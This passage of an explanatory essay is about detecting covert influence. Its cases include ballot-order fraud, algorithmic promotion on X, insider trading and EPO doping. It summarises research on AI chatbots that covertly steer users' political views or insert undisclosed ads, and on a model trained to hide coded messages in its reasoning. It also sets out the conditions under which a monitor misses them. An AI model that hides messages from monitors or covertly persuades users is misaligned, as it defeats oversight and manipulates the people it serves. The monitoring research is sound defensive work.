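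More detailed records allow stronger conclusions. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) examines the order in which ballots came up during a count. At one Russian polling station the order looked random. At another, three packs of identical ballots for pro-administration candidates interrupted a random-looking sequence. Even if each honest ballot had a 50% chance of matching the one before, the probability of 30 matches in a row starting at a given ballot would be about one in a billion. The final total discards the order, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain more evidence than the full sequence. The paper also uses physical evidence from the ballots, which can help show that they were swapped.

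### A jump in engagement on X

Election analysts have the returns from nearly every polling station, but outsiders know much less about how a social network chooses what to show. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) studied engagement with posts by Elon Musk, the owner of X, between January and October 2024. They found that engagement rose suddenly around 13 July, the day he endorsed Donald Trump for president. The table compares his account with other prominent political accounts. The last column divides his growth factor by theirs.

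| Measure | Increase for Musk | Increase for the other accounts | Musk's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

Somebody at X may have changed the algorithm to promote Musk's posts. Graham and Andrejevic note that Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers do this in 2023. But the comparison removes only influences that affected all the accounts equally, such as growing interest in the election, and not the effects of events that drew particular attention to Musk. His endorsement came shortly after an attempt to assassinate Trump, which could have sent many people to his account without any change to the algorithm.

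Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* criticises Graham and Andrejevic's report for not mentioning the assassination attempt on Trump. It also points out that the report used only ten accounts, and that the Democratic-leaning ones belonged to politicians while the Republican-leaning ones belonged to commentators and one of Trump's sons. The recommendation code X had made public couldn't settle the question, because it was incomplete and hadn't been updated since July 2023. Graham and Andrejevic agree that nobody can be sure without access to X's systems.

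Researchers can examine the feed more directly by creating their own accounts. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 of them before the 2024 election to record what X recommended. About half the posts in users' timelines came from accounts they didn't follow, and new accounts saw a right-leaning selection by default. This is better evidence about the feed than engagement figures, because the researchers controlled whom each account followed. It still doesn't show that anybody meant to favour one side, since an algorithm that promotes whatever gets the most attention could produce the same bias.

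### Finding hidden messages through their effects

A watcher may have a complete record of all messages and still find nothing, because perfect steganography leaves their distribution unchanged. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, suggest testing what the recipient can do with a message instead. They compare the recipient with a *sentinel*, a trusted AI model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The *steganographic gap* is

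recipient's improvement from seeing the message − sentinel's improvement from seeing it.

A positive gap means the message contains useful information that only the recipient can read. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the recipient's actions depend on both the message and the secret code. A complete record of the channel would therefore have to include both.

Anwar and colleagues had a language model track which side of a coin was up after a series of flips, and trained it to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails in its written reasoning. The same model was both sender and recipient, and its reasoning improved its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that knew none of the code words gained about 8% as much, while one that knew two of the four gained 37 points.

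The method tests for secret codes, so it doesn't flag a bias that anyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained another model to summarise loan applications with a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. The tone influenced the model's later decisions, but the sentinel could use the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap.

This is a controlled comparison because the watcher can give both models the same message or withhold it. Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the method. The watcher must be able to intercept and replay the message, test the response without causing real harm, and see the effect during the test, so a message that tells an AI to act next year would go unnoticed.

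The watcher also has to choose a suitable task and a capable sentinel. A weaker sentinel sometimes gained more from ordinary, readable reasoning than the recipient did, which made the gap negative. In another experiment, the researchers disguised the letters in the reasoning but left the digits unchanged. The sentinel could still use the numbers to solve mathematics problems, so there was almost no gap on that task. The gap was large when the task was instead to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation.

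## How much does covert influence move people in experiments?

The imaginary restaurant example assumed that a fixed share of customers would follow the assistant's advice. Real people may ignore a nudge, resist it or soon forget it, so researchers have to measure the leverage of covert persuasion by experiment. Few have tried this outside a survey, partly because secretly persuading people raises ethical problems. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses one attempt, in which researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit and had to stop after a public backlash.

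### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

The most informative experiment so far is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arms:

- a chatbot that stealthily argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally,
- an unmodified chatbot,
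- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The smaller figure is hard to tell from zero. With about 1,050 people in each arm, chance alone would typically make two arms differ by 0.044 standard deviations, or by about 0.03 if people's earlier answers explained half of the variation in their later answers. By this rough calculation, the stealth chatbot's true effect could be zero or around 0.1. Even 0.1 is well below the effect of the overt conversation.

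The average effect may be small because the chatbot's arguments were weak, or because it had few chances to make them, since it had to wait for users to raise the subject. If only one user in ten did, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, its effect on that tenth would be 0.34 standard deviations, almost as large as that of the overt conversation. The overt conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a stealth chatbot over two months of ordinary use, but it doesn't isolate how persuasive a hidden argument is compared with an open one.

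### Detecting a one-point shift

Suppose a watcher suspects a chatbot of this kind of steering and can give a trusted one to some users, chosen at random. After a while, the watcher asks everyone the same yes-or-no question. If opinion is evenly split, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the number of people needed in each group is

2 × 0.5² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference².

The 1.96 gives a two-sided test a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.01, the test needs about 39,000 people in each group.

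| Effect | Size (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 120 |
| Eight weeks of stealth, on the full attitude scale | 0.034 | 13,600 |
| 1 point on an evenly split yes-or-no question | 0.02 | 39,000 |
| Half a point on the same question | 0.01 | 157,000 |

The watcher would need fewer people if it asked them before as well as after. If their earlier answers explained half of the variation in their later ones, it would need half as many people.

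A watcher without a random comparison group has to rely on something like opinion polls, whose errors are partly shared across polls. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that polls for the US midterm elections of November 2026 underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. An error of that size would hide a one-point shift, however many people the pollsters interviewed.

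Finding a slant in the chatbot's answers takes far fewer people. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes an audit by Princeton University researchers in which 167 people in five states with close Senate races asked ChatGPT the same political questions through their own accounts. Each person asked every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of them on and twice with it off. The repeated answers gave the researchers a baseline for how much ChatGPT varies from one run to the next. Two AI models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

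Switching memory on changed the answers by more than the run-to-run variation (0.16 standard deviations, p < 0.001). There was weaker evidence that it shifted them towards the user's party (0.08 standard deviations, p = 0.07). These results are preliminary, and personalisation isn't covert steering. But the audit detected a subtle difference in a chatbot's answers with a few hundred times fewer participants than a watcher would need to detect a one-point change in people's opinions.

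### One point in a close election

In the 2020 US presidential election, Joe Biden won Georgia by about 0.2 percentage points, Arizona by 0.3 and Wisconsin by 0.6. If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 2 points, which is enough to reverse any of these results.

The stealth chatbot would have achieved less than that, because it argued against whatever each person already believed. If it had done so with both candidates' supporters, its effects would largely have cancelled out. Someone trying to elect one candidate would target only the other candidate's supporters, who are about half of voters. If 1% of them switched candidates, the margin would change by 1 point. If only a third of voters used the chatbot, the margin would change by a third of a point, about the size of Biden's lead in Arizona.

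If the best forecasts of the margin in an even race have a standard deviation of error of about 4 points, a hidden shift of 1 point is a quarter of a standard deviation. The shift raises the chance of winning for the candidate it helps from 50% to 60%, but the result provides only 0.03 nats of evidence that the shift occurred.

This example assumes that a change of opinion in a survey becomes a change of vote, which is doubtful. A person can change their mind about one economic policy and still vote for the same party, or stay at home. In three experiments, about one in 25 American voters and one in ten Canadian and Polish voters changed how they said they would vote after talking to a chatbot that supported a candidate. David Rand, a senior author, said in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". He also said that a third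 of the persuasive effect remained after a month in the United States, and half in a British study.

Attitudes can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but the conversations that changed attitudes the most did not reliably change behaviour the most. A one-point shift in a survey could therefore correspond to a larger or smaller shift in votes, though a smaller one is more likely because persuasion fades.

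For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion may therefore be about as powerful as a conventional advertising campaign. That effect is modest, but campaigns spend heavily to achieve effects of that size.

### Does secrecy make persuasion stronger?

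An intervener might hide because people resist persuasion when they recognise it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults. Each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed not to reveal its persuasive aim. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the experimenters varied what they told people beforehand.

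| What people were told | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 12.6 |
| That they were talking to an AI | 13.1 |
| The same, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no difference, probably because 98–99% of people in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot anyway. Revealing the aim and instructions halved the effect. People who saw them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. But even the first group knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the chatbot, so the persuasion was not completely covert, and fuller secrecy might have had a larger effect.

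A mere suspicion of bias also weakens persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT changed their minds 28% less when a short message beforehand said it was biased against their party.

In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Here, by contrast, telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded them. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was instructed to persuade without facts or reasoned argument.

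These two findings conflict less than they seem to. The conspiracy study compared 132 people who knew the AI's aim with 333 who didn't. The researchers had planned group sizes that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect from disclosure. They had only about a one in three chance of detecting a 28% reduction. The disclosures also differed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read that the chatbot had orders to conceal its purpose, which is a better reason for distrust than learning that it will argue with you. It may also be easier to discount an argument for a debatable policy than specific evidence against a factual claim.

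In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better fund by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as effective when the experimenters presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

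In these experiments, admitting the aim reduced the persuasive effect by anywhere from nothing to half. The stealth chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of the overt conversation, partly because it could seldom speak. If people are willing to listen, an intervener who only wants to change their minds would usually do better to argue openly. Secrecy is more useful for avoiding the consequences of exposure. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned the chatbot's instructions, they favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. A company caught secretly slanting its assistant could also lose customers.

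### Slant in everyday tools

AI can persuade people without presenting an argument. In experiments published in *Science Advances* in 2026, about 2,500 people wrote about political and social issues with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' own attitudes moved towards it. Warning people about the bias did not prevent this. A writing assistant also has more opportunities to influence people than the stealth chatbot had, because it can make a suggestion in every sentence.

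People seem to be bad at noticing this sort of influence. In the shopping experiment described earlier, fewer than 4% of people detected sponsored placements. In another experiment, 179 people did everyday online tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one inserted undisclosed advertisements, and one labelled its advertisements. The researchers concluded that people probably wouldn't notice undisclosed advertisements in a chatbot's responses (*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, AIhub, 2026).

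A slant that nobody intended may have little effect in conversation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a side with models that discussed the issue in their usual way. The models told to argue clearly moved people towards their side, while the others had no detectable effect. The result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. This is reassuring about the models and issues in that study, but smaller effects are still possible and could add up across hundreds of millions of users.

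The largest experiment on covert influence ran for one week in January 2012, when Facebook secretly changed what 689,003 users saw. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in 2014. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was only 0.1 percentage points lower, or about 0.02 standard deviations.

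That is the same size as a one-point shift on an evenly split question, so it would also take about 39,000 people in each group to detect. Facebook had roughly 155,000 in each and could measure the effect easily. Outsiders couldn't, because they didn't know which users were in which group, so the experiment stayed hidden until Facebook's researchers published it. Many people were then angry that nobody had asked for their consent.

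### Persuasive power and opportunities

Under good conditions, AI is now better at open persuasion than any group of people researchers have tested. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems moved opinions on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another of their experiments, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

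This advantage depended on how much the AI could write. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A covert persuader faces a similar limit, because users would almost certainly notice if a chatbot answered an unrelated question with dozens of claims about trade policy.

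Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). An intervener who wants lasting influence therefore has to keep repeating the message, which gives an auditor more conversations to examine, or act shortly before a decision, which gives everyone less time to notice.

Influence over a population depends on the effect of each conversation and the number of conversations. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates whether people receive a message from whether they accept it. It estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by conventional methods (cited in Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good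 persuader. But don't panic, yet*). The saving is much smaller than the chatbot's skill alone would suggest.

Campaigns that sent AI-written text messages in 2026 ran into this difficulty. One political firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that its more than 3 million messages had led to about 35,000 conversations. If one in 25 of those conversations changed a person's intended vote, as in the American experiment, the firm would have gained about 1,400 intended votes, or one for every 2,100 messages.

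A widely used assistant doesn't have this problem, because its users start the conversations themselves. However, they mostly want to talk about things other than politics. The assistant could steer conversations towards politics, but this would produce the sort of pattern an auditor would look for.

Tadepalli argues that experiments greatly overstate how much AI persuades people in real life, because their participants have agreed to pay attention. He points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, about 90% on the Republican side, and that the Republicans lost heavily and did worse than their polls. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some replied to their own posts because nobody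 else did.

This is good evidence against large effects, but it can't rule out small ones. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and other influences on voters could easily have hidden a one-point gain. Most of the examples also involve openly political messages or fake accounts. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out cases in which an AI controls what a platform recommends, which would be closer to covert steering of a service people already use.

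The record of known operations is also biased towards failures, since it omits influence campaigns that work and stay hidden. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* that some attempts may have gone unnoticed and may come to light only much later. He added that people who were targeted have a reason to keep quiet about it.

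## How do insider traders and doping athletes trade gain against detection?

Insider traders and doping athletes both seek an advantage secretly and risk punishment if they are caught. An insider trader buys or sells shares using important information that the public doesn't have, such as news of a coming merger. Larger trades earn more but look more unusual. Similarly, larger doses of a banned drug generally help athletes more but also change their blood test results more.

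### Kyle's model of a market

The standard model of trading on private information comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. Its simplest form has one round of trading and three kinds of participant:

- An insider knows what a share will be worth after an announcement.
- Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, for example because they need cash.
- A market maker sees only the total order (everyone's purchases minus everyone's sales) and sets a price at which it breaks even on average.

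Let *S* be the standard deviation of the share's future value and *U* that of the noise traders' total order. The market maker raises the price by *c* for every share in the total order. If the share is really worth *g* more than its present price and the insider buys *x* shares, the insider's own order raises the price by *cx*. The expected profit is therefore

*x*(*g* − *cx*),

which is largest when *x* = *g*/(2*c*). Write *b* for 1/(2*c*), so that the insider buys *bg* shares.

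The market maker sets the price equal to its best estimate of the share's value. If all the quantities are normally distributed, that estimate rises with each share in the total order by

*c* = *bS*²/(*b*²*S*² + *U*²).

Replacing *c* with 1/(2*b*) gives *bS* = *U*. Since *bS* is the standard deviation of the insider's orders and *U* is that of the noise traders' total, the two vary equally. The insider's average profit is *SU*/2, so doubling the noise doubles the profit.

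Suppose *S* is $10 and *U* is 10,000 shares. If an insider knows the share is worth $10 more than its price, the insider buys 10,000 shares. This raises the price by $5 on average, which leaves a profit of $5 a share, or $50,000.

The market maker in this model assumes from the start that an insider is trading, and nobody tests for wrongdoing. The insider holds back only because a larger order would push the price closer to the share's true value. The insider's advantage depends on hiding whether they are buying or selling. Someone who doesn't know which it is sees the orders only as extra variation, as with the secretly owned restaurants.

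A regulator who knew the normal variance of noise traders' orders could test the total order flow for insider trading. Before the announcement, the insider's orders double the variance of the total, which provides about 0.15 nats of evidence on average. Once the news is out, the regulator knows which way an insider would have traded, and the average rises to 0.5 nats. Even then, a test of the total with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect an insider order as large as one standard deviation of the noise traders' orders only 26% of the time. In practice, regulators can also examine individual accounts.

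### Hiding in a larger crowd

If there are *N* independent noise traders, the typical size of their total order grows as √*N*, and so do the insider's order and profit. This resembles the square-root law, although it results from prices rather than detection.

Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Wealth or Stealth?*, add a risk of prosecution that rises with the size of the insider's order and falls with the size of the crowd, *N*. When the penalty is proportional to profit, the insider's best order depends on how well the crowd hides it. If the regulator reacts to unusual total orders, an order can grow as √*N* without raising the risk of prosecution, and the insider's best order grows at that rate. If the crowd hides orders less well, the best order grows more slowly.

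Ma and colleagues fitted this model to data on 320 defendants whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had charged in the 1980s. The fit gave an exponent of roughly 0.25 instead of 0.5. They estimated that an insider's trade was about 17 times as large as an ordinary trader's, but only a thirteenth of the scale of all ordinary trades combined.

This fit is weak evidence about scaling, because it averages over all the cases instead of comparing busy shares with quiet ones. It also implies that the noise traders' total order had a standard deviation of over 200,000 shares a day, while the average volume of all trading was 114,000. That is possible only if a few days of very high volume dominate the figure. On an ordinary day, the insider's order would have been a much larger part of the total.

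### What traders do when the risk changes

*Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2024) collects more than 6,500 trades from 530 SEC investigations, covering 1995 to 2018. The information was valuable, as share prices moved by an average of 49% for mergers and 18% for company earnings between the tip and the public announcement.

Their version of Kyle's model includes a regulator who looks for abnormal orders. Without legal risk, the insider trades most heavily just before the announcement. With legal risk, the insider trades less in total and spreads the trades more evenly, so a larger share of them comes earlier. This agrees with the earlier result that equal nudges leave the least evidence.

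Kacperczyk and Pagnotta tested these predictions on two changes in legal risk that individual traders didn't control:

- In 2014 a US appeals court narrowed the law on insider trading in *United States v. Newman and Chiasson*. The ruling mainly helped people who had received tips through social connections. Their trading volume rose by 0.31 standard deviations, and they traded later.
- Preet Bharara, a federal prosecutor in New York with a reputation for pursuing insider traders, raised the risk in his district. During his tenure, traders there reduced their normalised share of market volume by 67%. They also seemed to trade earlier, but that change was not statistically significant.

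Traders in Bharara's district also became more selective, acting on tips that were worth more on average. An intervener would do the same if every act carried some fixed risk of exposure, because small gains would not justify that risk.

*Becker Meets Kyle* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2019), an earlier version of the research, reports that among insiders who split their trades, the median trader spread them over 71% of the time between the tip and the announcement. But about 20% traded on only one day. Waiting is also risky, since the news may leak or someone else may trade on it first. Insiders split their trades less before mergers, whose announcement dates are uncertain, than before other events.

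The earlier version also looks at 19 investigations that judges dismissed for lack of evidence. Compared with a group of traders who received modest penalties, the traders in these cases split their trades less and traded more heavily relative to normal volume. This fits the idea that people who believe they are acting lawfully make less effort to hide.

The direction of these changes therefore supports the theory, but none of these tests measures whether hidden trading follows a square-root law. Many insiders also traded conspicuously. On days when they traded, they accounted on average for 11% of the volume in the company's shares and 34% of the volume in its options.

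### How much insider trading goes undetected?

Prosecutions reveal only detected insider trading. *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?* (Patel and Putniņš, 2021) uses 453 prosecuted cases between 1996 and 2016 to estimate the rest. It fits two equations together, one for the probability that insider trading preceded an announcement and the other for the probability that such trading led to prosecution.

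| Announcement | Estimated share with insider trading | Estimated share of that trading prosecuted |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | 19.8% (95% interval 16.2–22.8%) | 13.8% (12.0–15.8%) |
| Quarterly earnings | 5.1% (3.1–8.9%) | 14.3% (11.1–16.6%) |

A low number of prosecutions could mean that few people break the law or that regulators miss most of those who do. To separate these explanations, Patel and Putniņš needed some factors that affect only the decision to break the law and others that affect only the chance of prosecution. They assumed, for example, that how easily a share trades affects only the decision, and that unusual prices and volumes just before an announcement affect only the chance of prosecution, because an insider can't foresee them.

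The last assumption is doubtful because an insider's own trades help produce those unusual prices and volumes. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's results suggest that insiders take this into account.

The merger figures are also not fully consistent. Regulators prosecuted insider trading in 5.4% of mergers (365 of 6,712), but the model predicts only 3–4%. If insiders traded before 20% of mergers, the observed rate suggests that the chance of prosecution may be about 27% rather than 14%, though most cases would still go unpunished.

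In a separate study, Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam looked for unusual options trading before mergers. According to PBS's *Study* (2014), they found that up to 25% of deals from 1996 to 2012 may have involved insider trading. The Conversation reports that fewer than 5% led to litigation. These results roughly agree with Patel and Putniņš's. However, rumours can also cause unusual options trading, and insiders don't always use options.

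Some evidence supports Kyle's prediction about noise. Patel and Putniņš estimate that insider trading is more common in shares that are easier to trade, where an insider can make larger trades without moving the price much. A one-standard-deviation rise in turnover before a merger increased the estimated probability of insider trading by 11.6% of its average.

Fines alone might not deter many people when the chance of prosecution is so low. Among the prosecuted traders in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's 2024 data, the median profit was about $95,000 and the median financial penalty was $160,000. A 14% chance of losing $160,000 costs about $22,000 on average. Prison and the loss of a career may deter people more.

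Larger penalties may also be a poor substitute for closer scrutiny. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (Qiao and Xia, 2026) models a regulator who investigates while the insider is still trading. In the model, insiders trade more aggressively when investigators become less diligent, and raising the penalties doesn't make up for the weaker scrutiny. Even with steady scrutiny, trading can intensify just before the announcement, when the regulator has little time left to intervene. These results are theoretical and describe a market with very many noise traders.

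### The Athlete Biological Passport

Endurance athletes can cheat with erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. These cells contain haemoglobin, which carries oxygen to the muscles. Direct tests are designed to detect synthetic EPO itself, but it disappears from the body while the extra red cells remain.

The Athlete Biological Passport instead tracks the effects of doping through several values in an athlete's blood over time, including haemoglobin concentration and the proportion of young red cells. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* describes how the passport uses Bayesian statistics to calculate a normal range for each athlete and update it after each test. A value outside the range can lead to targeted direct tests, and officials can also use the passport by itself as evidence of doping.

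A personal baseline makes the test more sensitive because it removes the differences between people. Suppose athletes' average values on a blood test have a standard deviation of 10 units, and one athlete's readings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 5. Measured against the whole population, a rise of 10 units is 0.9 standard deviations, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it 23% of the time. Measured against a well-established personal average, the same rise is 2 standard deviations, and the test would detect it 64% of the time.

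But an athlete who dopes steadily from the first sample makes the raised values look normal, and repeated testing requires wider limits than a single test.

### Very small doses

In a trial with cyclists, the passport identified 91.3% of those who had received EPO (*Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*). The researchers expected it to detect a smaller share in practice, because athletes may use smaller doses and testers don't know when they took them.

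The review *Altitude and Erythropoietin* describes an experiment in which Ashenden and colleagues gave ten athletes very small doses. The passport flagged none of them, yet the total amount of haemoglobin in their blood rose by up to 10%. The review notes that a 5% rise is enough to improve performance at sea level.

The result doesn't prove that the passport can't detect such doses, because a test that caught 26% of users would still miss all ten athletes about 5% of the time. The researchers also took no samples after the doses stopped, when the body normally makes fewer new red cells and the passport might have detected the drop. They measured haemoglobin rather than race times, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster very small doses make an athlete.

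A 10% gain without detection is compatible with the theory, which allows only a fraction of a natural standard deviation to stay hidden, because that limit applies to what the watcher measures. The passport measures the *concentration* of haemoglobin, which also depends on how much fluid is in the blood, whereas the athlete benefits from the total amount.

Researchers can measure total haemoglobin mass by having people breathe a little carbon monoxide, as Durussel, Daskalaki and colleagues (2013) did in *Haemoglobin Mass and Running Time Trial Performance after Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Administration*. If the typical error of one measurement were 2%, a 10% rise between two measurements would be 3.5 times the standard deviation of their difference. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect that rise about 97% of the time.

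Another approach is to look for changes in gene activity. *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* reports that very small doses changed the activity of nine genes in 14 trained people. But exercise alone also changed the activity of one of these genes, so a test would have to rule out such innocent causes.

*Altitude and Erythropoietin* reports that athletes switched to very small doses of EPO after tests for it appeared, a change in the direction the theory predicts. The dosing experiments can't show whether athletes also follow the square-root law when officials test more often, because the researchers chose the doses.

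Officials who knew the average for clean athletes could also detect doping across a sport by pooling many athletes' results, much as an auditor could combine the logs of the 100 restaurant assistants. But they would still have little evidence against any one athlete.

### Informants, documents and searches

Many cheats who could survive a statistical test are exposed by informants. In 2010 a US law created a programme that pays whistleblowers for information about securities violations. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's earlier sample includes 187 insider-trading cases from 2011 to 2015, and 47 of them came through this programme. The other 140 had no precisely stated source. Some may have started with a statistical alarm and others with a different kind of tip, so at least a quarter of the 187 cases began with an informant.

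Patel and Putniņš estimate that the programme roughly tripled the chance of prosecution for insider trading before earnings announcements. However, they compared the years before and after 2010, so other changes in enforcement may have contributed to the increase.

An unusual trade also doesn't prove that the trader had inside information, so investigators usually have to find out who told whom. Nathan's *Insider Trading Enforcement* lists federal agents, informants and cooperating witnesses among the sources of US criminal cases. Fortune (2014) reports that the authorities investigating the hedge fund SAC Capital pressed junior employees to give evidence against their superiors. Some traders there had used coded language that made intercepted calls and emails hard to interpret.

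Some of the best-known doping cases also depended on witnesses and searches. In 1998 customs officers found EPO and other drugs in a car belonging to the Festina cycling team, days before the Tour de France. In 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency based its case against the cyclist Lance Armstrong largely on sworn testimony, including that of 11 former teammates. These cases don't show what share of dopers is caught this way.

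Prosecuted insiders are also an unrepresentative sample, because the most successful ones never appear in it. If regulators look for sharp price rises, the cases they find will make insider trading seem to move prices more than it usually does. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that careless traders are probably overrepresented in their data, so insiders in general may respond to legal risk even more strongly than the estimates suggest. To check this, they separately examined cases that exchanges, brokers and industry regulators had referred to the SEC, probably because of unusual trading. Even these traders became more cautious when the legal risk rose.

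Doping researchers can avoid part of this problem by giving the drug to volunteers and counting how many the passport misses. The researchers know exactly who took the drug, whereas financial regulators have no complete list of who traded on inside information. However, volunteers may differ from elite athletes who dope with expert help.
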